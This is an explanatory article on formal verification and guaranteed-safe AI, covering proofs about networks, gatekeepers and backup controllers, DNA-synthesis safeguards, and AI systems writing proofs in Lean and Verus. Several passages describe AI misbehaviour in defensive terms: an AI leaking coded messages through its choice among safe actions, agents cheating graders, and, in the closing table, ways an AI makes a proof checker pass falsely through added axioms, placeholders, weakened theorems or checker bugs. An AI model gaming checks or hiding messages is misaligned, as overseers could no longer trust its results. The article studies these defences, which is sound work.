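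*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds for a small part of a real language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Using five samples, it bounds the attention in one of the model's first two layers when the input varies slightly. The bounds help researchers check an explanation of that layer, but they don't limit what GPT-2 writes.

### Compact proofs

A person who understands how a network works might find a shorter proof than a tool that uses only the network's weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

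Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on that accuracy, so their theorem covered all possible inputs rather than only those near a single input.

The models had learned a simple algorithm. Increasing a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, so a 12 received around 40 times as much attention as a 9. The models then copied the number that received the most attention.

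The researchers compared 102 ways of turning this understanding into a proof. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
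| The same without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof relies on a property of one-layer transformers without the usual extra components. If such a model is right on certain simple inputs made from the numbers in a sequence, it must also be right on the sequence itself. Using this property cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven figure by less than five percentage points.

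Shorter proofs lose far more, for the same reason interval arithmetic failed on the two-ReLU example. Bounding two terms separately lets a quantity they share take different values in each. The averaging trick reduces this mismatch by moving the average of one term into the other before bounding them. Here it doubled the accuracy proved with about the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's account of its structure. The proof that ran the model on every input left about 2³⁰ numbers unexplained, while the shorter proofs left between 2¹² and 2¹⁴. Bounds also tended to be tighter for models that matched the simplified account of attention more closely, even among proofs of the same length, so a proof can help to assess how good an explanation is.

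The main difficulty was noise, the small errors introduced when the researchers replaced several of the model's matrices with simple approximations. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, and this assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound worthless. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers.

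They present their results as preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs. They acknowledge that they studied a toy task and gained no qualitatively new insights from the proofs. As one remedy, they suggest estimating the typical case, which would give up the certainty of a worst-case bound.

Dougherty reads the paper as roughly a negative result. He argues that if the computation needed grows at a barely subcubic rate for a toy problem in a toy model, proofs about a state-of-the-art transformer would take too much computation. The growth rate alone is weak evidence for this. The growth is cubic in vocabulary size, and even with 50,000 tokens, a cubic proof about four-token inputs would take a modern graphics processor only seconds or minutes. The bounds' rapid deterioration in a single-layer model is better evidence for his pessimism, because errors have more chances to compound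 in a deeper model.

Later work has mostly used compact proofs for a different purpose, which is to judge explanations of a model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them this way and cites two further papers, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

### No formula for "safe"

Even with a verifier that could prove any true statement about a language model in a second, the user would still have to define the set S of unsafe outputs. A ban on particular strings is easy to specify, but a model could satisfy it while still producing paraphrases of them. A second neural network could classify outputs as harmful or harmless, but the proof would then show only that the model never produces anything the classifier rejects, and the classifier makes mistakes too.

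Defining harm is a separate problem from computing the proof. In the toy task, the property to prove was obvious, since everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest, and the only question was how hard the proof would be to compute. Faster computers and better provers make proofs easier to compute, but they don't help define harm.

Even a well-defined property can be too weak. A robustness proof doesn't cover a photograph unlike any the engineers checked. A proof of 95.3% average accuracy on the toy task allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, and an attacker could choose inputs that produce them.

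### Where such proofs are useful now

Small controllers avoid both obstacles. They have few inputs, so a verifier can divide the whole input range into manageable pieces. Engineers can also state the requirements in terms of distances, speeds or voltages.

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. When researchers first tried to verify their properties, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The counterexamples are also useful because engineers can replay each failure.

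Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft component has left. One type of requirement is that the estimate falls in an expected range whenever the sensor readings are in given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 problems and found violations in 17. For electricity grids, verifiers can check whether a network's proposed power flows stay close to the limits of generators and lines. The benchmark's designers admit, however, that the changes in demand it includes do not exactly match physical laws.

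As with the grid controller, a proof that the aircraft stay apart would also need a model of how they move. Two of the competition's benchmarks include such a model for simple control tasks. They also pair the controller with a learned certificate, a second network that helps prove the whole system safe or stable.

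## Can an AI system be guaranteed safe relative to a model of the world?

An AI system can be guaranteed safe relative to a model of the world if people can set reliable bounds on how its surroundings behave. Engineers can prove that a controlled system stays within safe limits in a model, even if they know nothing about the AI that proposes the actions. The proof applies to reality only while reality stays within the bounds in the model. Most of the dispute about guaranteed safe AI is over whether anyone can set such bounds for the most important problems.

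### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

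The definition places a condition on each component. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must return a quantitative result, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

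These conditions leave room for very different levels of rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Three from each ranking show the range:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | A model formally verified against the laws of physics |
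| Safety specification | The opinions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | An estimate that would become exact with unlimited computing time | A proof, or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

One system can mix levels. Its designers might model its sensors rigorously and the people around it more crudely.

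The definition is looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it allows estimates that converge on the right answer only as computing time grows without limit. Such an estimate may be badly wrong when someone has to act on it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a strong guarantee needs a verifier that can at least report how much it has left to cover.

A safety specification also differs from the rewards that developers use to train many AI systems, because a system must be able to satisfy the specification completely. An unbounded reward can always be higher, so the system always has a reason to seek more reward.

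### Keeping a tank at or below 50 degrees

Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a chemical tank, which must never exceed 50 degrees. At each step the AI chooses a change u, and the surroundings add a disturbance w. The world model is:

next temperature = T + u + w, where w is between −1 and 1.

The tank also has a simple backup controller, which always chooses a change of −3. A gatekeeper checks each change that the AI proposes and assumes the worst disturbance. It allows the change only if

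T + u + 1 ≤ 50.

At 46 degrees, a change of +2 passes because the worst result is 49. A change of +4 could give 51, so the gatekeeper refuses it and the backup acts instead, which leaves the tank at 44 degrees or less. The proof that the tank never overheats is another induction:

1. The tank starts at 50 degrees or less.
2. Suppose it is at 50 or less now. If the AI's change passes the check, the next temperature is also at most 50. If the change fails, the backup brings the temperature to at most 50 − 3 + 1 = 48.
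3. The temperature therefore never exceeds 50, however long the tank runs.

As with any gatekeeper, the theorem holds however the AI works, even if the AI is trying to overheat the tank.

This world model is an over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real tank can do and perhaps more. It permits any sequence of disturbances between −1 and 1, including an endless run of +1 that may never occur. The model is also nondeterministic, meaning it allows these possibilities without assigning them probabilities. It is wrong only if a disturbance falls outside the range, whereas a probabilistic model can be wrong about how often each disturbance occurs.

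A wider over-approximation is more likely to include reality, but it rules out more actions and, if it is too wide, makes the safety proof fail. If the engineers widen the range to between −3 and 3, the proof still works because the backup can cancel a disturbance of 3. But the gatekeeper must now block a change of +2 at 46 degrees, since the result could be 51. If the range extends to 4, the proof fails because the tank can warm up by a degree per step even with the backup running.

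An AI could also misuse its freedom to choose among safe actions. By varying the temperature within the permitted range, it could send a coded message to anyone who watches the thermometer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only one that meets the specification. If the specification asked for the largest permitted change, only +3 would pass at 46 degrees. The AI could then convey at most one bit of information per step, by answering or declining to answer.

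### When the world leaves the model

Suppose the engineers measured the disturbances in calm conditions, but a faulty valve can produce a disturbance of 4 degrees. The gatekeeper still allows a change of +2 at 46 degrees, so the tank may reach 52. The proof contains no mistake, but the guarantee no longer holds because the proof assumed smaller disturbances.

The engineers may be able to say how likely the assumption is to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

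(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the risk that some disturbance leaves the range during 10,000 steps is at most 1%. The risk of overheating is no higher, and may be much lower, because a large disturbance does no harm when the tank is cool.

At one step a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. A million steps take less than twelve days, and by then the formula allows a 63% risk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, then moving to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. Shorter periods are also easier to verify. Renewal reduces the total risk only if the engineers use it to check or correct the model. Otherwise, a hundred short periods carry the same risk as one long period of the same total length.

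A proof can also cover a limited number of steps when safety can't be guaranteed indefinitely. With disturbances of up to 4, the tank warms by at most one degree a step while the backup runs. If it starts at 40 degrees, the first ten steps are provably safe, but the eleventh is not. That is enough if the operators can drain the tank within ten steps.

The figure of one in a million has to come from evidence, because no proof supplies it. Three million steps without an excessive disturbance would support it with 95% confidence, but only if future conditions resembled those measured. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem with testing AI directly. A self-driving car's million safe miles become weaker evidence if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars. A world model therefore still depends on observation, although measuring disturbances in a tank may be easier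 than testing everything an AI might do.

They can also keep checking the model after deployment. A runtime monitor compares each observation with what the model allows. Suppose the tank is at 40 degrees and the AI adds 2. If the next reading is 44.5, the disturbance was 2.5, which is more than the model allows. The tank is still safe, but the model is wrong, so the monitor switches to the backup, which can still cool the tank against disturbances of that size. A monitor is less useful against one sudden shock, because the AI's 2 degrees and a disturbance of 4 could take the tank from 46 to 52 before the monitor detected anything.

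Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but he has objected that it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. He is right about unconditional guarantees, but a conditional guarantee does need a monitor, and engineers can work out exactly what to monitor from its stated conditions.

### Backup controllers

Engineers have long used a similar arrangement called a simplex architecture. As *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes it, a verified baseline controller overrides a more advanced one when the system risks leaving its safe limits. The advanced controller can then be an unverified neural network.

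Ammann recommends a version called black-box simplex, in which engineers only have to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next action. This requires looking just a couple of steps ahead.

A state can be safe without being recoverable. Suppose the tank's cooler takes one step to start, and during that step only the disturbance acts. The tank is safe at 50 degrees, but it could reach 51 before cooling begins. The highest recoverable temperature is therefore 49. The gatekeeper can still allow a change of +2 at 46 degrees, where the worst result is 49. It must refuse the same change at 47 degrees because the tank might reach 50, which is not recoverable.

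This design greatly reduces how much people must prove about the AI, but makes them depend on the backup. In a chemical plant, engineers can install a stronger cooler if the proof fails. A medical AI may have no such backup, because withholding treatment can also harm the patient.

### Learned certificates

In the tank, a single temperature limit separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. An aircraft's safety depends on its speed, angle, height and other quantities together, and that boundary may have a complicated shape. Researchers therefore train neural networks to find a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state and lets them prove long-term safety one step at a time.

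Control engineers used two kinds of certificate long before they used neural networks. A Lyapunov function is like height in a bowl. If it keeps falling, the system must settle towards the bottom. A barrier function has low values where the system starts and high values where it is unsafe, and no permitted step can raise the value past a certain level in between. The tank's temperature is a barrier function, with 50 as the level.

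Random disturbances need a different kind of certificate, because even a good controller may occasionally be unlucky. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced one for systems that must reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region. They called it a reach-avoid supermartingale. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, set out the conditions that such a function V has to meet:

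1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number greater than 1.
4. Until the system reaches the target, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step, wherever it is no higher than λ.

Suppose λ = 20 and each run stops when it reaches the target or V reaches 20. If more than one run in twenty reached 20, those runs alone would bring the average of V above 1. But the average starts at 1 or less and never rises. At least 95% of runs therefore avoid the unsafe region. They also reach the target, since V can't keep falling by a fixed amount on average without becoming negative.

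A neural network can propose V, but a verifier has to check the conditions for every state in the region. The training method requires the system's equations and the probabilities of the disturbances, and it assumes that each disturbance is independent of the last. This is a stronger assumption than the one in the tank example, where each disturbance only had to be between −1 and 1. A heatwave could push the temperature up by half a degree at every step and stay within that range, but the disturbances would no longer be independent.

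For long tasks, the 2023 method trains a separate controller and certificate for each stage. The guaranteed probabilities multiply, so ten stages at 95% give a guarantee of only 60% for the whole task. Žikelić and colleagues therefore proved a tighter limit on the risk at each stage. They tested the method in a simulated environment of nine rooms with random disturbances.

Recent results cover only small systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports controllers and certificates for four systems, guaranteeing that each reaches its target safely with at least 95% probability. One system was chaotic even without noise, and the noise made it harder to control. But the training method works only for systems whose state can be described by five or fewer numbers, and even a small electricity grid needs more.

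*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the need for more scalable methods acute. It describes an alternative that derives a statistical guarantee from the same samples used to train the certificate. This method scales better and doesn't need a model of the system in advance, but the result is only "probably approximately correct", which means that the guarantee has some chance of failing and leaves some cases uncovered.

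### Can people model enough of the physical world?

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann considered one of the two most substantive, argues that formal proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so verifying the software could remove at most about a fifth of that risk.

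He also objects that even a good model needs data about the starting conditions. A research team that included scientists at Google spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. If predicting an AI's effect on a person requires a detailed model of that person's brain, the necessary data will not exist for a long time.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the temperature itself. Data about the starting conditions can also be incomplete. If the tank's thermometer shows only that the temperature is between 44 and 46, the gatekeeper can assume 46 and still allow a change of +2.

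This answer works for the tank because an initial uncertainty of two degrees stays at two degrees unless new disturbances add to it. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty grows until the model allows almost any outcome. The model is still an over-approximation, but it doesn't let us prove much. Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for domains dominated by chaotic behaviour.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that it will work much more widely. He called it "risible" to claim that people can build over-approximations that are both sound and narrow enough to be useful. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat. The simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that it had no certified limit on its error. The robot's success shows that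 a simple model can work well in practice, but proving in advance that it will is harder.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the framework only moves the problem, because the world model still has to be checked against reality. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and examining why each would or wouldn't cause harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps with the tank, where anyone with a thermometer can test the assumed range. It helps less as the model grows, because outsiders can't challenge assumptions they can't find or understand.

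They also argue that any AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a planner needs to find only one route to its goal, while a safety proof has to cover every route the model allows. The AI's understanding might also be encoded in weights that nobody can interpret.

Omohundro answers that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, as chip designers do by following rules that keep complicated physical effects under control, so they don't have to verify the world as they find it. He also maintains that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary experience. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

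The argument from design is more persuasive than the one from fundamental physics. If the proof for the tank fails, its owner can add insulation or buy a stronger cooler without modelling atoms. But the argument works better for settings that engineers control, and they can't redesign the weather, the human body or the people who talk to an AI.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but cite an urgent need for guarantees about advanced AI when arguing for its importance. He acknowledges that the two claims often come from different advocates. Ammann does not present the approach as a cure for all AI risk. She hopes that many narrow applications, each with its own model and specification, could together cover a wide range of uses.

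### DNA synthesis: predicting harm or enforcing a list

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA with a sequence its user specifies. Someone could use one to make a dangerous virus, so advocates have proposed formal guarantees for these machines. Much of the dispute arises because they have proposed different guarantees.

Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to propose that the machines verify that each sequence is safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson, objecting to a similar proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that precisely predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

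Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark did not intend the machine to judge which sequences are safe. People, such as a biosafety board, would approve a list, and the machine would refuse everything else:

the machine makes sequence s only if s is on the approved list.

This specification contains no biology because the software only has to compare the requested sequence with the list. Existing methods can verify a program that does this. Treating every unlisted sequence as dangerous is cautious, but it means researchers can't make a new sequence until the board approves it.

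The physical machine is harder to secure than the program. An attacker might bypass the check by rewiring the machine, so Omohundro's plan also needs tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson points out that users would still have to confirm that their machine matches the one the proof describes, which might require inspecting its circuits for defects and back doors.

The board would also have to predict harm, including harm from combinations of approved sequences. Dickson cites research in which scientists built an infectious horsepox virus from synthesised DNA fragments. Someone might similarly order several harmless-looking pieces and join them elsewhere. A verified machine would enforce the board's decisions perfectly but would not improve them.

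The critics' biological objections apply to one of the two guarantees described by Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro. The first guarantee covers a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine works from a list of forbidden sequences, it is less cautious than one using Omohundro's approved list, because an altered pathogen might not appear on the forbidden list. The second covers a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structures relate to disease. The objections apply to this guarantee because it requires a prediction of harm.

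Ammann defends a limited form of prediction. She argues that scientists don't need to simulate a body to show that a virus can't infect people. They could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, using a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If no interaction could let the virus into a cell, they could classify the virus as unable to infect people. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would need a much smaller simulation than the one Dickson describes.

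Her proposal shows how an over-approximation can shrink a problem. It still requires a reliable model of every relevant interaction, since one missed route into a cell would invalidate the result. It also leaves out other kinds of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert DNA directly into human cells, without a virus. Ammann combines the test with a wider plan for antibodies and monitoring, and acknowledges that the whole plan is beyond current capabilities.

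Enforcing an approved list is therefore much closer to practical use than predicting harm. It requires a proof about an ordinary machine, like the firewall proof on the electricity grid.

### What application projects have shown

In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project. A defender replied that the 2024 framework was less than a year old and that projects funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and others should serve as tests.

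In *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), ARIA aimed to improve both performance and robustness over existing operations in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Its examples included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. The call for application teams, reposted in Stotles' *Safeguarded AI*, asked teams to collect requirements from customers and turn them into simplified specifications, which ARIA planned to use as benchmarks for the whole programme.

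One team, SAILS, works on supply chains for medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. This preparation is useful because a guarantee about a supply chain requires a description of how the chain works and what its users consider a failure. But ARIA's account gives no measured improvement in deliveries, costs or safety, so it doesn't show that the project has met the target.

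ARIA has since dropped its planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment, as part of a shift towards cybersecurity. It is letting the existing projects finish and may extend a few. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of progress in AI, so the cancellation is not evidence that the first projects failed. But it removes a large part of the planned test of whether the approach works on physical systems.

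Other work on electricity grids resembles this design but provides no proof. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a neural network proposes changes to how a simulated grid is connected. A safety module simulates each proposal one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its permitted load, leaving the grid unchanged for that step. The researchers trained the network on one small test grid and ran it on larger grids without retraining.

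The safety module works like the tank's gatekeeper, but it checks one predicted future instead of every future a cautious model would allow. Its backup is to do nothing, which may be unsafe if a line is already overloaded. To make this a formal guarantee, engineers would have to limit the simulator's error and prove that doing nothing leaves the grid recoverable.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more detailed design for driving. The world model would include a set of traffic scenarios, with the road layout, the weather and the possible behaviour of other road users. The car would follow ranked rules within those scenarios and a smaller set of core safety rules outside them. Monitors would check whether the real situation still matched the model and switch to the backup in time to prevent harm.

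Dickson notes that today's self-driving cars come with no formal guarantee that they won't crash. Companies use formal methods on them, but the proofs concern simplified models of the car and its surroundings. He argues that a guarantee against crashes would be so valuable that one would already exist if it were remotely practical. Omohundro expects AI to change this by making formal work much easier, but easier proofs would not show that the modeled traffic scenarios cover what happens on real roads.

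### What advocates leave out

Ammann thinks the approach is best suited to domains that scientists understand well. She excludes chaotic systems, open conversation, and problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out. For example, a grid operator can forecast the demand of a million households without knowing when any one family will turn on its oven, but a carer's robot may depend on what one person does next.

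Dalrymple and colleagues are more ambitious, and include household robots and medical advice among their examples. They suggest modelling human behaviour with nondeterminism, which means listing everything a person might do without predicting which they will do. This could work for some physical dangers. If nobody in the house moves faster than two metres a second and a robot can stop in half a second, it can start braking whenever someone comes within one metre plus its own stopping distance. It will then stop before the person reaches it, and this can be proved without a theory of the person's intentions.

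The same robot might give someone advice that leads them to stop taking their medicine. A limit on walking speed does not help predict how a person will respond to advice, and almost no advice could be proved safe under a model that allowed every possible response. Ammann accepts that an advanced AI might exploit human psychology, which is one reason she wants to contain it. People would receive only outputs that a gatekeeper could check and would not deal with the AI directly.

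## How does an AI write a proof about ordinary software?

An AI writes a proof about ordinary software by trial and error. It drafts a program and a proof, runs a proof checker, reads the error messages and revises the draft until the checker accepts it. By autumn 2026, AI systems could prove nearly every theorem in several benchmarks of short programs. They still failed on about half of one harder set, and the best agent tested on whole software projects left more than a third unfinished.

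### The generate-and-check loop

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, applied this method to 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software. In one problem, the program has to reverse the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321. The work has seven steps:

1. State the intent. The program should reverse the digits of a 32-bit number and return 0 if the result does not fit into 32 bits.
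2. Write the specification. The program's output must equal the value of a short mathematical function, which reverses the digits using integers of unlimited size and gives 0 if the result is too large.
3. Write or import the code. Here the benchmark supplied a Rust program, and a tool called Aeneas translated it into Lean. In the translation, every operation that might overflow returns either a number or an explicit failure.
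4. Propose invariants and lemmas. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every round. A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps to prove a larger one.
5. Run the checker.
6. Repair the proof using the error messages, which show the step that failed or the goal that remains unproved.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the checker accepts the proof or the time runs out.

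Finding the invariant is often the hard part. A loop can run any number of times, so the checker cannot examine each round separately. The invariant is a statement that links one round to the next, as in the induction for insertion sort, and no method finds one for every program. For the digit problem, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed that the remaining number and the partial result are never negative, and that finishing the reversal from the current round gives the expected answer. It completed the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in roughly two minutes. It submitted three versions for official checking and could also run Lean on scratch copies in between.

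*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark and measured how much the error messages help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given the code and specification for 200 problems and asked to write proofs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust that relies on an SMT solver. The model solved 20.5% of the problems with ten independent attempts at each, and 48.5% when it had up to ten rounds to revise its failed proofs using the error messages. Later rounds helped less, with the second adding 7 percentage points and the tenth adding 1.5.

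Newer systems also divide the work among several agents. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon Web Services system in which an agent can delegate lemmas to other agents. Each works on its own copy of the project and returns only its findings, so failed attempts do not fill the first agent's limited memory. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. EasyProver also tries to prove that the statement is false. If it succeeds, the program or the specification is wrong, and further repairs to the proof would be useless.

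An AI that is allowed to change a program can make it easier to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, but only 201 for the originals. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

### Binary search and the 32-bit midpoint

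Binary search finds a target in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it. Its specification might be:

if the list a is in ascending order, the program returns a position that holds the target, or "absent" if no position does.

Suppose the AI writes this program for a list of n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
low = 0, high = n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
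    if a[mid] = target: return mid
    if a[mid] < target: low = mid + 1
    otherwise: high = mid − 1
return "absent"
```

It then proposes the invariant:

if the target is present, it lies between low and high.

The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, low and high are the first and last positions, so the invariant is true.
2. If a[mid] is smaller than the target, so is everything before it, because the list is in order. The target can only come after mid, so the invariant stays true when low becomes mid + 1. The mirror image of this argument covers the case where a[mid] is larger.
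3. Every round leaves fewer positions between low and high, so the loop must end.
4. If the loop ends without finding the target, low is greater than high and no positions lie between them. By the invariant, the target is absent.

The checker would still reject this draft, because nothing in it guarantees that mid is a position in the list. The AI can see from the error message that it needs a second invariant, that low is at least 0 and high is at most n − 1. The proof now succeeds if low, high and mid are integers of unlimited size.

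Many programs instead use 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, which the invariants allow in a list of more than two billion entries. Their sum, 3.5 billion, is too large. In languages where large numbers wrap around, the sum becomes −794,967,296, and the program looks for an entry at position −397,483,648. For the 32-bit version, the checker therefore requires a proof that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647, which the AI cannot supply because the claim is false.

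The AI can repair the program by calculating the midpoint differently:

mid = low + (high − low) / 2, rounded down.

With the same numbers, this gives 1.5 billion + 250 million = 1.75 billion. Neither high − low nor the midpoint is ever larger than high, so nothing overflows. The two formulas always give the same answer for integers of unlimited size, so the rest of the proof still works.

The AI could also have kept the original formula and added a precondition that the list has at most a billion entries. The checker would accept that proof too. But the precondition would change the specification, and only the people who need the program can say whether the limit is acceptable.

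Xie and colleagues include a verified binary search that uses the safer formula. Its invariant describes what the search has ruled out. Everything before low is smaller than the target, and everything from high onwards is at least as large. Their specification limits the list to 100,000 entries, so the simpler formula would also have been safe.

Verus has an integer type of unlimited size that exists only in specifications and proofs. Models often copy it into the program itself, which then fails to compile. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the VeriContest problems when given a plain-language description, but for 77.4% when given the formal specification alone.

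### Why nobody has to trust the prover

An unreliable prover wastes computing time but does no other harm, because a sound checker rejects every invalid proof. People can also ignore the search that led to the proof. In one example from Ganguly and colleagues, EasyProver tried several ways to complete a step. The successful attempt was about 30 tokens long, and the record of all the attempts was about 30,000 tokens long.

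An AI-written proof can be trusted only if the AI cannot alter the theorem, the program or the list of permitted axioms. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore let their agents write only the proof. The theorem and the translated program must match the original files byte for byte, and the researchers recheck every accepted proof from scratch in a clean copy of the project. Similarly, in EasyProver a separate program makes the final decision, regardless of what the agent reports or what Lean accepted during the search.

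The theorem is about the Lean version of the program, so anyone relying on it must also trust the translation from Rust. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results always matched those of the Rust programs. This is good evidence that the translator works correctly, but it covers only about a tenth of the 1,007 programs. For 27 problems, they had to rewrite part of the code or specification before the tools could translate it.

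### Training on the checker's verdicts

Developers can use the same verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a theorem, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the steps in the accepted proofs more likely. No person has to mark the attempts, and anyone can recheck the verdicts. Ganguly and colleagues list Goedel-Prover-V2, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover among the systems that improved through reinforcement learning and expert iteration. In expert iteration, developers add a model's successful proofs to its training data and repeat the process.

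Developers can also reward a model when its code passes tests, but the model may then learn to exploit the testing software. A proof covers every input, so it leaves fewer loopholes. Some remain because the model earns the reward for anything the checker accepts, including a correct proof of a useless specification. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the grader rejected the strongest agent's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to prove. Training a model without such a filter would reward it for cheating.

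If a model never proves a theorem, it has no successful attempt to learn from, so developers need many tasks that are hard but not too hard. Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS to produce them. One AI agent writes Rust solutions to programming puzzles. A second writes statements about those programs, some intended to be true and others false, and EasyProver tries to prove or refute each one. AEGIS has produced 11,533 candidate statements about 2,045 programs. Ganguly and colleagues propose training models on these statements but have not yet tested whether this improves a model.

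It is also unclear how much specialised training matters. Ganguly and colleagues cite a comparison in which Goedel-Code-Prover, a model trained to break proofs about programs into lemmas, proved 68.8% of the 189 Lean tasks in the Verina benchmark, while the general models proved at most 19.6%. EasyProver later settled all 189 using Anthropic's general model Fable 5 with no further training. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so some of that success may be due to EasyProver's search method.

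### How a passing check can mislead

An AI that cannot prove that low + high fits in 32 bits might still get the checker to accept its work. An honest mistake in the specification can also make a proof worthless.

| Problem | Example in the binary search | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| An added axiom | The AI declares as an axiom that low + high always fits | List every axiom the theorem depends on and allow only the standard ones |
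| An unproved placeholder | The AI marks the step with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | Reject every proof that depends on a placeholder |
| A weakened theorem | The AI deletes the requirement that the returned position holds the target | Compare the theorem with a locked original |
| A precondition that nothing satisfies | The specification covers only lists that cannot exist | Find an input that meets the precondition and check it |
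| A bug in the checker | The AI exploits a fault to "prove" that the sum fits | Keep the checker up to date and replay the proof in an independent one |

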